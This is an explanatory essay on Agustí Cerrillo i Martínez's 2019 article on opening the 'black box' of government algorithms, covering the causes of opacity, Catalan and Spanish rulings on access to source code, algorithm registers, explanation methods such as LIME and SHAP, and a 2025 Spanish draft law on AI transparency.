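# Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez on opening the black box of government algorithms

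## The 2019 article and why government algorithms are opaque

Algorithmic transparency is the availability of information about an algorithm's purpose, design, data and operation. An algorithm here is any set of rules that turns data into a result, whether people wrote the rules or a computer derived them from data. Public bodies use algorithms to check applications, choose premises to inspect and estimate risks, and the people affected often cannot find out how a particular result came about. Such systems are opaque, meaning that outsiders can see their results but cannot know or understand how they work, and lawyers and computer scientists call them black boxes.

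Opacity is a legal problem for public bodies, though it may not be for companies. Article 9.3 of the Spanish constitution forbids public authorities to act arbitrarily. In *Cap a la transparència algorítmica*, Cerrillo Martínez, Baim, Laukyte and colleagues (2024) warn that an authority may breach this rule when the people affected by a decision do not know the reasons for it.

Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez is professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university based in Barcelona. Before turning to algorithms, he studied public transparency and wrote about open data, records management and the prevention of corruption. He has continued to write about algorithms, most recently in a textbook chapter, *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (2026).

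Cerrillo's article on black boxes appeared in Catalan in 2019 as *Com obrir les caixes negres de les administracions públiques?*, with a subtitle about transparency and accountability. It is on pages 13 to 28 of issue 58 of the *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic*, though one of Cerrillo's own later reference lists wrongly gives issue 56. Its English title is *How Can We Open The Black Box Of Public Administration?* (2019), and some indexes may list it under "Martínez". The same issue carried several other articles on artificial intelligence in government, including *Las garantías jurídicas de la inteligencia artificial en la actividad administrativa* by Valero Torrijos (2019). That article reached its final accepted version on 18 May 2019, so the issue almost certainly did not come out before then. The full text of Cerrillo's article was not available for this account, which relies on the abstract,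 works that cite the article and his later writing.

In the abstract, Cerrillo starts from "smart governance", a model of government that he sees emerging as public bodies use algorithms more widely. He focuses on opacity, one of several risks the model carries. He looks for the factors that cause it, then describes ways to make algorithms more transparent by giving citizens access to their contents and information about how they work. He next discusses mechanisms for holding public bodies accountable by obliging them to explain and justify decisions they took with algorithms and to face review. He ends by suggesting an institutional framework. A later chapter of his, *Actividad administrativa automatizada y utilización de algoritmos*, from about 2021, helps clarify this framework. In it, he cites page 22 onwards of the 2019 article for the idea of a body that would oversee the introduction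 of artificial intelligence in public administration and check how algorithms work.

### Smart governance and the algorithms it runs on

Cerrillo had set out the idea of smart governance a year earlier, in *Datos masivos y datos abiertos para una gobernanza inteligente* (Cerrillo-Martínez, 2018). Under this model, public bodies make intensive use of the data they generate and work more closely with citizens and companies to manage and analyse them. He expected it to bring better results, more openness and more public participation. When he discussed the analysis of very large data sets, the examples of risk he gave were mostly statistical, such as accumulated noise and spurious correlations.

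The 2019 article therefore addresses a problem for Cerrillo i Martínez's own model of smart governance, which promises a more open administration but depends on tools that can make it less open. In *Reptes de l'ús de la intel·ligència artificial a les administracions públiques*, a teaching text published in February 2020, Cerrillo i Martínez (2020) writes that algorithms can make public bodies more efficient and at the same time less transparent. In the chapter from about 2021, he lists other risks: errors, biases that lead to discrimination, and limits on people's freedom to choose which services they receive. Opacity makes these risks harder to deal with, because someone must be able to look inside a system, or at least test it, to show that any of them has occurred.

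What do public bodies actually do with algorithms? The 2020 text has a long list. Some systems analyse data, for instance to predict which buildings are likely to catch fire or to detect fraud. Others support a human decision, as when software warns a school that a pupil may drop out, and a few take the decision, for example by allocating subsidies. Chatbots answer questions from the public. Cerrillo names three Spanish systems that bear heavily on individuals:

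- VioGén, which the state secretariat for security uses to follow cases of gender violence.
- RisCanvi, with which the Catalan government assesses risks among the prison population.
- VeriPol, which the National Police adopted to detect false crime reports.

People would understandably want to look inside these algorithms, because the output can matter a great deal to a prisoner, a woman who has reported her partner, or someone who says a thief took their phone. The list also includes a forest-fire detector and a chatbot that helps people find emergency services, for which the demand would be less pressing. Cerrillo i Martínez (2021), in *L'ús d'algoritmes en la presa de decisions administratives*, adds number-plate reading and driverless urban transport, though he describes the projects he lists there as experimental.

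### Written rules and learned models

Two quite different kinds of thing go under the name "algorithm", and they are opaque in different ways.

Cerrillo i Martínez explains in the 2020 text that, in the older kind, experts identify the rules and criteria for a decision and programmers write them into the software. Much routine automation still works on fixed instructions. His chapter from about 2021 describes how the Spanish social security administration uses software robots to register self-employed workers, which cut the handling time from minutes to seconds. These robots follow preset steps and exercise no judgement. If a program with fixed instructions turns a person down, a programmer with access to its source code (the instructions people wrote for the computer) can find the line that led to the refusal.

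In machine learning, developers supply data about past cases, and a learning procedure searches the data for patterns and correlations. These patterns, rather than instructions written by a person, form the model that produces the result. The developers measure statistically how good the model is, improve it if necessary, and then run it on new cases.

Suppose an office wants to find subsidy applications that probably contain errors. A written rule might flag every application that lacks a tax certificate. A learned model might instead combine two hundred details of each application, giving each a weight that fits earlier cases. The source code would show how the program calculates and applies the weights, but it would not contain an explanation, in terms an applicant could dispute, of why this combination of details counts as suspicious. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, makes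 such explanations even harder to find, and Cerrillo says that practically all users find such a system unintelligible.

A written rule is as opaque to an applicant as a learned model if the office does not release the code, as happened in the BOSCO case that later reached the Supreme Court. Cerrillo's 2020 definition of an algorithm covers any procedure that solves a problem by reducing it to a set of rules, but in parts of the later chapter he uses "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably, and only for systems that learn from data. A reader who adopts the narrower usage may attribute opacity to complex mathematics, when quite often someone has decided not to publish the code.

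### Where the opacity comes from

The 2019 article's abstract mentions only "factors", so it is uncertain how the article sorts the causes. In *La transparencia algorítmica* (2025), Cerrillo i Martínez and Clara Velasco Rico, an administrative lawyer at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, divide them into technical, legal and organisational ones. But in the 2020 text, much closer in time to the article, Cerrillo i Martínez grouped them differently: people lack access to information about the algorithm, they cannot understand it, or someone wants to protect its content. There is therefore no good reason to date the 2025 scheme to 2019.

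Both versions draw on earlier writers. Cerrillo cites Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015), on the secret algorithms behind money and information, for the image of the black box. He and his co-authors cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell for the idea that opacity has several causes. Her 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* separated deliberate secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and a mismatch between how machine-learning models work and how people reason. The 2020 grouping is closer to hers because it includes citizens who receive the code but cannot understand it, whom the 2025 headings do not obviously cover. The 2025 headings indicate more clearly who would have to act.

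The boundaries between types of obstacle are partly subjective. Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, treats trade secrets as an economic obstacle and privacy law as a socio-political one, whereas Cerrillo and Velasco Rico call both legal.

#### Technical causes

In its purest form, the technical cause of opacity is a model that nobody can interpret. Neither the applicant nor the official who acts on the output can trace how a person's data led to the result, and to a large extent the developers can't either. In the 2020 text, Cerrillo i Martínez says that with complex systems that learn and keep improving, it is almost impossible, technically, to know which data produced a given result. He also mentions that these systems are dynamic. If a model keeps changing, a description of last year's version may not explain this year's refusal, so any useful disclosure would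 have to identify the version in use on the day of the decision.

Publishing the code does little about this. Cerrillo calls access to the algorithm necessary for transparency but not sufficient, and other writers largely agree. *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, an article in a journal of public law, argues that the workings of an algorithm may be knowable without being comprehensible, so a right to see source code is not enough by itself. The remedies that might work on an unreadable model are testing its behaviour on many cases and explainability, meaning the ability to give an affected person understandable reasons for a particular result. A public body could also choose a simpler model. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico describe the dilemma for suppliers, who want to keep their systems efficient and accurate while making them intelligible to users and regulators.

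Two other problems classed as technical are much easier to fix. The first, which Cerrillo Martínez and colleagues note following Burrell, is that outsiders may know little or nothing about the data that developers used to train a system, or about the rules for processing some data and discarding others. This information is knowable in principle, because somebody chose the data, and an auditor could learn most of what they need from a decent written record. The second problem arises when a citizen cannot read code. A plain-language description helps, as does an expert who reads the code on the citizen's behalf, but neither helps with a model that experts cannot read either.

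#### Legal causes

An algorithm can be opaque even when someone understands it, or could, because the law allows or requires them to keep it from others. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico name intellectual and industrial property and the protection of personal data as limits on what a public body may disclose, and they add cybersecurity to the interests that regulators have to weigh. Property rights and trade secrets protect the algorithm's design, especially its code. Data protection covers records about identifiable people, such as the past cases from which a model learned, and has little bearing on the design. Security arguments concern details that would help an attacker. An office that cites one of these grounds has therefore not necessarily justified withholding everything else.

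Algorithms can also be opaque to the administration that uses them. According to the 2020 text, government contractors commonly insist on confidentiality clauses or deliver closed applications without the source code. If a public body never received the code, it cannot give it to a citizen who asks, even if it is willing. The body has to demand the code and its documentation in the contract, as a condition of purchase.

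For cases where a supplier's rights really are at stake, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico cite a proposal by Azuaje Pirela and Finol González (2020) for institutional mechanisms that would allow supervision without compromising innovation. One such mechanism might be an oversight body that inspects the code in confidence. This would keep the code from the supplier's competitors while letting someone independent look for errors. However, a person refused a benefit would still not see the code and would have to trust the inspector.

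There is disagreement about how far ordinary transparency law can overcome these barriers. Gutiérrez David, in *Administraciones inteligentes y acceso al código fuente y los algoritmos públicos*, argues that such law can and should help citizens understand algorithmic decisions that affect them. Spain's 2013 transparency act gives people a right to request public information, but it has an exception, which Cerrillo cited in 2020, for the confidentiality or secrecy of decision-making processes. Read broadly, this exception could let an office refuse to explain the step an applicant most wants to know about.

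#### Organisational causes

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico observe that public bodies frequently fail to provide timely, current information on their systems because they do not have it. The chapter from about 2021 points out that an outside company may have built the algorithm. In the 2020 text, Cerrillo goes further, saying that public bodies are often unaware that they are using algorithms at all. In that case, the public does not even know that the system exists, so nobody can file a sensible request about it.

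This is probably the easiest cause to fix. A public body has to make an inventory of its systems, give someone the job of keeping it current, and publish it, for instance as a public register. That takes staff time and what Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico call governance of artificial intelligence and data, but it doesn't require a breakthrough in explaining neural networks.

In other cases the office has the information but withholds it so that people cannot game the system. The 2025 paper credits this point to the philosopher Paul de Laat (2018), and Cerrillo i Martínez gives the example of a tax evader who learns how the anti-fraud algorithm works and avoids detection. The worry is reasonable for tax fraud, because if inspectors reveal that they look closely at cash payments above a certain sum, some people will make smaller payments and keep cheating.

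But the argument about gaming depends on whether a person can change what the algorithm measures without changing the fact the office cares about. A prisoner cannot change how many past convictions they have. An applicant for a benefit with an income limit can get below the limit only by earning less or lying, and the limit is normally published anyway. Fear of gaming is therefore a weak reason to keep systems like these secret. Even a tax office could publish its system's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, and show the thresholds and weights only to an auditor.

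## Making the algorithm public: code, descriptions, data and registers

A public body can give people the algorithm itself or tell them how it works. Cerrillo mentions both routes in the abstract of the 2019 article, without listing particular tools. In 2025, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico reviewed what administrations in Spain and elsewhere had tried: answering requests for information, publishing details without being asked, releasing source code, describing systems in ordinary language, opening up data and keeping registers. These tools overlap a good deal, since a register is mostly a collection of descriptions and a citizen can use the right of access to ask for code. They differ in who has to act first and in how much they let an outsider check.

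### Asking for the algorithm

Under the right of access, disclosure starts with a request. Anyone may ask a public body for information it holds, and the body must provide it unless a legal exception applies. Anyone who is refused can complain to an independent authority, which in Catalonia is the Comissió de Garantia del Dret d'Accés a la Informació Pública (GAIP). Velasco Rico was its vice-president in 2025.

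GAIP's main cases on algorithms came from a teacher who had applied several times, without success, to sit on the boards that mark Catalonia's university entrance exams. The work is paid, and the teacher wanted to check that the organisers really chose people by lot. The organisers drew a four-digit "seed" number, and the candidates whose numbers were closest to it came first. But the boards also had to balance men and women, and in each subject at least 40% of the markers had to come from universities and at least 40% from secondary schools. A program therefore went through the list repeatedly until every place was filled. Candidates could see the seed and the final list, but not how the program used the seed to produce the list.

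The teacher's first complaint shows that the right of access covers only information a body already has. GAIP (2016) held that a justification of the selection was not public information if the organisers would have to write it specially. This limit matters a lot for algorithms, because a refused applicant usually wants an explanation, and often nobody has written one.

The teacher then asked for "the mathematical algorithm". The inter-university council, which ran the selection, refused. It relied on the exception for confidential decision-making and said that disclosure could disrupt the selection. GAIP ruled for the teacher in its *Resolució de 21 de setembre de 2016* (2016). The commission reasoned that an algorithm is a kind of information, whether expressed in words, mathematics or computer language, so it is public information when the administration holds it. In Catalonia the confidentiality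 exception applies only if a statute makes the procedure confidential, and no statute did. The commission also saw no reason for secrecy, because the algorithm applied fixed legal requirements and left no room for discretion, while the candidates had an obvious interest in checking that it treated them equally.

That last argument would be weaker where people could game the system, as with tax fraud, but the rest of the reasoning applies to any algorithm.

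GAIP distinguished the algorithm from the source code that implements it. When GAIP asked the council to explain its objection, the council sent a description of the algorithm in plain words and said it now opposed only the release of the code. GAIP ordered the council to hand over the mathematical version of the algorithm or, if there wasn't one, the description. The council had produced the description because of the complaint, so the teacher probably could not have demanded it a few months earlier.

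The algorithm had no mathematical version because, as the Catalan government's computing centre explained in February 2017, programmers had translated the functional requirements straight into code. The teacher got the description, could not verify the draw with it, and asked for the code.

In GAIP's *Resolució 200/2017, de 21 de juny* (2017), the commission held that source code is public information, just as photographs and plans are. The council had asked the Catalan information security centre whether releasing the code would endanger public security, but after more than six weeks it had received no answer, and the commission decided without one. The commission could not see how knowledge of this program would endanger anybody, and it added that the way to prevent tampering is to restrict access to the computers that run the program. A supplier's rights did not prevent release either,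 because the Catalan government owned the software.

The teacher won the code thirteen months after asking for the algorithm. Both rulings also restricted how the teacher could use the material. In the 2017 ruling, GAIP allowed the teacher to use the code to check the selection, but not to distribute it or use it for other purposes without the government's permission. The teacher could presumably show it to a programmer, but could not post it online for other candidates. The right of access works case by case, and what one person obtains doesn't necessarily become available to anyone else.

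The state transparency council, which hears complaints about national bodies, reached a similar view on 20 May 2021. The request concerned the algorithm the social security treasury uses to calculate pensions, in particular the percentages for completed years of service. According to the extracts that Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico quote, the council had no doubt that this was public information. It added that, until other mechanisms such as independent audits or supervisory bodies offer equivalent guarantees, the only effective remedy for people who feel harmed by the results, and for citizens in general, is access to the algorithm and its code.

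The council's reasoning therefore depends on Spain having no oversight body like the one Cerrillo suggested in 2019. If Spain created one, a government office could quote the same passage to argue that citizens no longer need the code. That would be a bad trade for people like the teacher, because a supervisor with hundreds of systems to inspect might never check the ones exam boards use.

The outcome of a Spanish request for code is hard to predict. An office could invoke several exceptions in the 2013 transparency act, including those for the investigation of offences, inspection work, commercial interests and intellectual property, although Valero Torrijos insists that a refusal must explain why the protected interest prevails in the particular case. Gutiérrez David, writing shortly before the pensions decision, found few Spanish cases and noted that the state council and GAIP applied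 different criteria. The state council had refused the request for the BOSCO code. She found more decisions in France, where the equivalent commission had ruled on 13 requests involving source code and sided with the requester in eight. She also cites a study by Katherine Fink, which found that US federal agencies received 73 requests for code or algorithms between 2012 and 2016. They granted 21 and refused 30, and the rest were pending or had no known outcome.

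### Publishing without a request

Under active publication, public bodies release information without waiting for a request, so people can learn about systems they didn't know to ask about. Spain once had a rule of this kind for software. Article 45.4 of Law 30/1992, the old general statute on administrative procedure, required the competent authority to approve in advance each program that public bodies were going to use to exercise their powers, and to publicise its characteristics.

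Cerrillo i Martínez writes that administrations repeatedly ignored the duty and that Law 11/2007 dropped it. The requirement of prior approval survives in tax law. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico credit both the 2019 article and Valero Torrijos's article in the same issue for the observation that the duty was lost and for the proposal to restore it. The proposal is therefore one of the few concrete ones that can be dated to 2019 with some confidence.

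Valero Torrijos also argues that current law already imposes something like the old duty. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires a public body to settle the specifications, maintenance and supervision of a system before it automates a decision. He says the body must do this through a formal act and, because of the public interest at stake, publish that act officially. Without publication, the act has no effect and the body may not use the system. This would be a much stronger sanction than any in the 1992 rule. However, he accepts that a literal reading of article 41 excludes systems whose results an official has to validate.

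The 1992 duty might not have achieved much even if administrations had obeyed it. "Characteristics" is a vague word, and an office might have met the duty with a program's name and a line about its purpose. The timing was the valuable part, because people would have heard about a program before administrations used it to make decisions about them.

Article 11.1.i of Royal Decree 203/2021 is the nearest thing to a successor, and it is more precise about content. It requires every public body to keep an up-to-date list of its automated administrative actions in its electronic office, the official website through which people deal with it. For each action, the body must describe the design and operation, the accountability and transparency mechanisms, and the data used for configuration and learning. Cerrillo i Martínez notes that the list covers automated services as well as formal procedures.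 Article 13.2 requires the national administration to include the decision that authorised each action as well.

The weak point is the phrase "automated administrative action", which in Spanish law means an act that a public body carries out entirely by electronic means, with no official directly involved. Cerrillo Martínez (2026) writes in *Actuació automatitzada, robotitzada i intel·ligent*, the Catalan version of his textbook chapter, that public bodies most commonly use artificial intelligence to support a person who then decides. On a literal reading, an office could leave a risk score off its list because an official looks at the score before signing, even if the official nearly always follows it.

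The Valencian transparency law, Law 1/2022, avoids this difficulty. Its article 16 covers algorithmic or artificial intelligence systems that affect administrative procedures or public services, which appears to include those that only advise. Public bodies must explain in understandable terms how each system is designed and how it works, state its level of risk and give a contact point. *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial pública* (Cotino Hueso, 2023) singles the law out as an advance and notes that the national transparency act has no specific rule on algorithms. However, as Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico summarise it, article 16 does not mention training data. The royal decree does, so a rule that combined the two would be better than either.

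According to Cerrillo i Martínez, Catalonia uses its electronic office to publish the decisions that authorise automated actions, and Galicia also publishes them in full in its official gazette. A 2021 law in Aragon leaves the criteria for publishing decision trees and source code to later regulations.

All these rules leave the writing to the office that runs the system. If it misunderstands its own software, it will publish the misunderstanding.

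### What a description, the code and the data would each reveal

In an invented example, a regional government offers aid to households with an annual income of 12,000 euros or less, but a programmer types "less than 12,000". The program then refuses an eligible household with an income of exactly 12,000 euros.

The description on the government's website would probably repeat the rule that income can be up to 12,000 euros, because its writer would have worked from the regulation and had no reason to suspect an error in the program. The household can see from the description that it should have received the aid, which helps with an appeal, but it can't find out why it didn't or whether the same thing has happened to others. Some readers might also take "up to" to exclude 12,000 itself. Ordinary language is ambiguous, which is why GAIP preferred a mathematical version in the exam-board case.

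A programmer with the regulation and the code could find the line that compares the income with the ceiling and see that the sign was wrong. They would need the version of the code that the office actually ran, and a reason to check it.

Data on past decisions could expose the error without anyone reading the code. If households with incomes of 11,999 euros got the aid and otherwise similar ones with 12,000 did not, an analyst would soon notice the difference. But this works only if some households reported exactly 12,000 euros and the office published exact incomes. The office might well group incomes into bands to protect privacy, and then a few wrong refusals would be hard to notice in a band from 10,000 to 12,000 euros that was mostly approvals.

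Suppose the office had trained a model on earlier decisions instead of writing the rule. The source code would contain instructions for training the model and applying its weights, but the number 12,000 might not appear anywhere. A programmer could read every line and still not know what happens to a household at the ceiling. If officials had wrongly refused such households in the past, the model could have picked up the error from their decisions, even if there was nothing wrong with the code.

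To find it, a checker would need the trained model, including its weights, and preferably the training data. They could then run made-up applications that were identical except for incomes of 11,999, 12,000 and 12,001 euros, and compare the results. An office could also let outsiders run this test without giving them the model.

Practice is some way behind. Some administrations, including Barcelona city council, have accounts on GitHub, a public platform for sharing software, where they post code. But Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico report that this is generally ordinary software, not artificial intelligence. Releasing it still has value, because published code is most useful for ordinary software, where a reader can catch errors like the mistake about the ceiling. For learned models, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico want a description in natural language as well as the code, and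 they suggest programming methods that make a system easier to audit.

When a supplier's secrets block release, Valero Torrijos points to proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true, such as that a program has a certain property, without revealing anything else about it. Someone still has to choose the right property to prove. An office could truthfully prove that its program applied the same test to every household, but that would not show whether "less than 12,000" was the correct test.

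Catalonia has a working model for publishing descriptions of algorithms. In 2023 the AOC, a consortium that provides digital services to Catalan public bodies, began publishing a card on its transparency portal for each artificial intelligence algorithm it uses. Each card explains the algorithm's purpose and general operation, then gives technical detail. It also covers known risks and biases, what the consortium did about them, and where to appeal. Readers can send comments to the developers. The format seems sensible, but the first card dealt with chatbots for services such as digital certificates, and a card for a system that can refuse a person's request would be more informative.

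Open data is the least developed of these tools. Under Spain's 2007 law on the reuse of public sector information, administrations must try, where possible and appropriate, to provide their documents in open, machine-readable formats. This is much weaker than a duty to publish a model's training data. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico consider access to data necessary for supervising algorithms, but find that open data portals still do not usually include the data algorithms use. Where data protection law prevents administrations from publishing the records themselves, the royal decree's reference to "the data used" probably has to mean a description of the data, though this is not explicit in the wording.

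### Registers

An algorithm register gathers descriptions in one place, so that a citizen can find a system without knowing which office runs it. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up the first well-known ones. Eurocities, a network of European cities, has since promoted a common standard with up to 49 fields of information in six categories, covering a system from testing to periodic review. Shared fields let people compare systems across cities, but someone must first decide which systems belong in a register and which entries the public may see. In *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir los algoritmos públicos?*, Calabuig, Cotino and colleagues (2024) advise Spanish administrations on setting up registers.

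Progress has been uneven. The survey by Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico describes the position in March 2025, when the United Kingdom had the firmest obligation of the places discussed here. Its government provides a standard template, guidance and a public collection of completed records. Since 2024 it has required all central departments to use the standard, and it plans to extend this requirement to other public bodies. Scotland has a separate register, which then listed ten systems and was intended to track each one from conception to withdrawal.

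The Dutch parliament passed a motion urging the government to create a register showing which algorithms it uses, for what purposes and with which databases. There is a Dutch standard for the register's entries, but the motion had not become law by March 2025. Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Eindhoven had signed up to the Eurocities standard.

Catalonia's government approved a register in 2024 and was still developing it a year later. A separate Catalan register for health care had recorded 170 tools, but the public could see only aggregate figures. In April 2021 Barcelona promised a municipal register that all citizens could consult, but it was still not running almost four years later. Tarragona provided for a register in an ordinance of September 2024, and Localret, a consortium of Catalan local authorities, has included one in a model ordinance for councils. The delays recall the 1992 duty,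 which administrations ignored even though it required less of them.

Outsiders have compiled their own registers where official ones are missing or incomplete. Researchers built one for Canada from access-to-information requests, parliamentary questions, press reports and government contracts, and a university laboratory in Chile runs another. In Catalonia, an umbrella group of social organisations identified 12 systems that public bodies were using or developing. These lists are useful, but they can include only systems about which some information is public.

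The European Union's AI Act also provides for a database. Once the relevant rules apply, anyone who wants to market or deploy a high-risk system must first register it there. The public will be able to consult the entries, except in certain sensitive areas.

The household in the invented example could learn from a good register entry that a program had handled its application, which office was responsible and where to complain. The entry would probably repeat that the aid is for incomes of up to 12,000 euros, so someone would still have to read the code or test the program to find the mistake.

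## Answering for automated decisions, and the draft law of 2025

Suppose the household that the program refused at exactly 12,000 euros finds a programmer who reads the code and spots the wrong sign. The household now knows more about the system than the office does, but it still has no aid. Accountability adds someone with a duty to reply and someone with the power to reverse the refusal. Disclosure supplies evidence, but an office could publish everything and ignore whatever readers found without breaking any transparency rule.

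In the abstract of the 2019 article, Cerrillo i Martínez presents accountability mechanisms only in general terms, without naming audits, impact assessments or any article of Spanish law. In the chapter from about 2021, he credits his ideas on human supervision to a 2020 article. The oversight body is the only specific accountability tool that can be firmly traced to 2019.

### Who has to answer

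Article 41.2 of Law 40/2015 requires a public body, before it automates an act, to name the unit or units that will define the specifications, program the system, maintain it, supervise it and, where appropriate, audit it and its source code. It must also name the body that will answer if someone challenges the result. *Cap a la transparència algorítmica* gives a longer list of things people need to know, including who decided to introduce the system, for what purpose, and what part humans play in it.

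The body that answers a challenge may not be the one that maintains the program. In the invented case, the housing department could accept the household's appeal and pay the aid, but if nobody told the regional computing centre, the program would keep applying "less than 12,000" to everyone else.

The household is also entitled to reasons. Article 35 of Law 39/2015, the general statute on administrative procedure, lists the acts for which a public body must give them. notin.es' *Necesidad de motivación e invalidez de los actos administrativos* argues that decisions based on algorithms are subject to general legal principles even if no special rule covers them. It treats reasons as a formal requirement, whereas Quintana, in a 2026 outline of the law on public algorithms, lists them as a substantive one.

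The refusal letter could meet a purely formal requirement by stating that the household's income was too high and citing the regulation, even though the statement about income was wrong. Cerrillo Martínez writes that explaining an automated decision requires more than the usual reasons, which need only refer briefly to facts and law. The office should also say, for example, which data the algorithm used.

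The household can use the ordinary appeals, first within the administration and then in the administrative courts. Cerrillo i Martínez adds that the people who decide these appeals must know enough to judge what an algorithm did. They also need access to the algorithm. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico cite the lawyer Isaac Martín Delgado, who holds that the algorithm should be part of the case file, which the parties may consult. In 2017 the regional administrative tribunal of Lazio, in Italy, recognised a right of access to the algorithm that managed teachers' transfers between provinces, reasoning that the program could count as a computerised administrative act.

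Appeals correct one case at a time, and only for people who suspect a mistake. Impact assessments and audits don't depend on a complaint. Assessments look for possible harm before a system goes into use, and audits check how it actually behaves. An assessment of the aid program might well have missed the typing error, but an auditor who tested incomes around the ceiling would have found it. Article 41 leaves audits optional. Gamero and Berning (2025) discuss assessment, audit and supervision in a paper from the same research project as the 2025 draft.

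Cerrillo i Martínez seems to have used "institutional framework for 'good, smart governance'" to mean mainly the oversight body. In the later chapter, he gives its aims as reliability (legal and technical security), transparency and accountability. So "good" adds these standards to a model that is otherwise about using data well.

Spain has since created something similar. A law of December 2021 provided for a national agency to supervise artificial intelligence, known as AESIA, and the government approved its statute in 2023. Cerrillo Martínez explains that supervision depends on each office's knowledge and resources, and that the agency is a response to the limits of both. It is legally independent of the administrations it supervises. But it covers artificial intelligence, in companies as well as public bodies, and a program that compares an income with a typed ceiling probably doesn't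 count as artificial intelligence.

### Transparency for supervisors, explanations for the person affected

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico distinguish transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. They see transparency as serving the regulators, auditors and experts who supervise a system, and explainability as serving the person affected, who needs to know which factors were decisive and how to contest the decision. They describe transparency as a structural requirement before the decision and explainability as a safeguard after it. They tie explainability to the right to an effective remedy in article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand.

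The division is useful, but the same person can fall on both sides of it. The teacher in the exam-board case was a disappointed candidate who was also, in effect, auditing the draw. A description in friendly language would have satisfied the second heading but not the first.

An office can make a learned model explainable by choosing a type that people can read, such as a small decision tree, or by applying an explanation method afterwards. LIME and SHAP, the best-known of these methods, require only the ability to run the model, not its source code.

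LIME, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a model's result for one person. It makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs them through the model and records how the results change. It then fits a simple linear formula to those results, and the weights in the formula indicate which details mattered most for this person. The formula approximates the model only for data close to that person's.

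SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. It measures how much each detail changes the prediction when added to every possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average. Suppose a model gives a subsidy application a 70% chance of containing errors, against an average of 20%. SHAP might attribute 30 of the extra 50 points to a missing invoice, 15 to the applicant's postcode and 5 to the sum requested. With two hundred details there are far too many combinations to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

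Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico say that SHAP's mathematical properties ensure that an explanation is neither biased nor arbitrary. This claim is too strong, because those properties govern how SHAP divides credit among the inputs, and SHAP can give a consistent explanation of how a discriminatory model discriminates.

The two lawyers do warn, citing Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, that such explanations are approximations and not a full legal justification. Results can be unstable when the model is far from linear or when its variables overlap heavily, as income and postcode often do. Even if SHAP shows that the postcode added exactly 15 points, the office would still have to say which rule lets it hold a postcode against anyone.

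### The draft, clause by clause

The draft amendments on transparency come from DIGITAPIA, a research project led by Cerrillo and Velasco Rico. *Fundamentos normativos y competenciales de la propuesta normativa* (Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico, 2025) examines the constitutional and legal basis for national rules on public bodies' use of artificial intelligence, alongside the EU's AI Act. In *La regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España*, they bring together the project's proposals in seven chapters by specialists from several universities. The transparency clauses would change Law 39/2015, which sets out people's rights in administrative procedures, and Law 40/2015, which governs how public bodies operate.

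A new paragraph j in article 53 of Law 39/2015 would give the parties to a procedure a right to comprehensible information, in plain language, on the artificial intelligence systems used in automated action, their scope and how they work. Article 53 already lists the parties' rights, but none is specifically about algorithms. The new right concerns the system and doesn't expressly oblige the office to explain why the system refused a particular applicant. Under the authors' distinction it therefore counts as transparency, even though the person affected holds the right. The clause also leaves open whether the office must offer the information or may wait for a request.

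**Notice in the decision (article 88 of Law 39/2015).** A decision would have to state that it was automated, what consequences follow, and where on the official website to find more. This fills a serious gap, because people who don't know that a computer decided their case can't use rights that depend on it. The authors offer French law as a model, but as they describe it, French law also requires notice of the purpose and of the rules that define the processing. Under their clause, the recipient would have to look for that information on the website. The clause also doesn't address decisions in which an official signs what the algorithm recommends.

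**Published parameters, data and assessments (article 40 of Law 40/2015).** The official website would list automated actions with the details that the royal decree of 2021 already requires. It would also have to publish the parameters, rules and instructions behind each one, the available appeals, and the impact assessments that the AI Act requires. Moving the list into a statute would protect it, because a government can change a decree alone but needs parliament to change a statute. "Parameters" could mean the factors the program considers, such as income and household size, or two hundred numerical weights, and a supplier would fight having to publish the weights. The draft also has a small numbering problem, because article 38 of the current Law 40/2015 regulates the official website and article 40 covers something else.

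A new article 41 bis would establish a transparency principle requiring information on artificial intelligence systems to be complete, accessible, comprehensible, current and of good quality. Administrations would also have to ensure that the systems are designed so that people can trace how they worked and explain their automated actions. Law 40/2015 already has a general principle of transparency, but it was not written with AI models in mind.

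Article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, comes closer. The law was the first Spanish statute to deal with artificial intelligence in public administration, and the article refers to transparency, accountability, the capacity to interpret decisions, impact assessments and quality seals. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico rightly call it imprecise, since it mostly requires administrations to favour or promote these things. The new principle is firmer, but it doesn't define what counts as explainable. An office might claim that a printout from LIME is enough, or a court might decide that the duty rules out some neural networks.

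The draft's new article 41 tri would require administrations to approve a system before using it. They would have to determine its technical specifications, the basic characteristics of the model, the training data, and the arrangements for supervision and audit. They would also have to consider whether anyone can explain the system's decisions comprehensibly. Article 41 currently deals mainly with who is responsible for these matters. The draft adds substantive requirements, partly to restore the prior approval that Spain lost when the 1992 duty ended. The new article sets out very little of the procedure its title refers to. It doesn't say who proposes a system, who may object, or what happens to decisions that an unapproved system has already made.

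Some of this may belong in the companion paper, where Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) propose criteria for when and how to automate, with guarantees for the people affected. In *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, Huergo Lora considers the prior question of whether public bodies need specific legal authority to use artificial intelligence.

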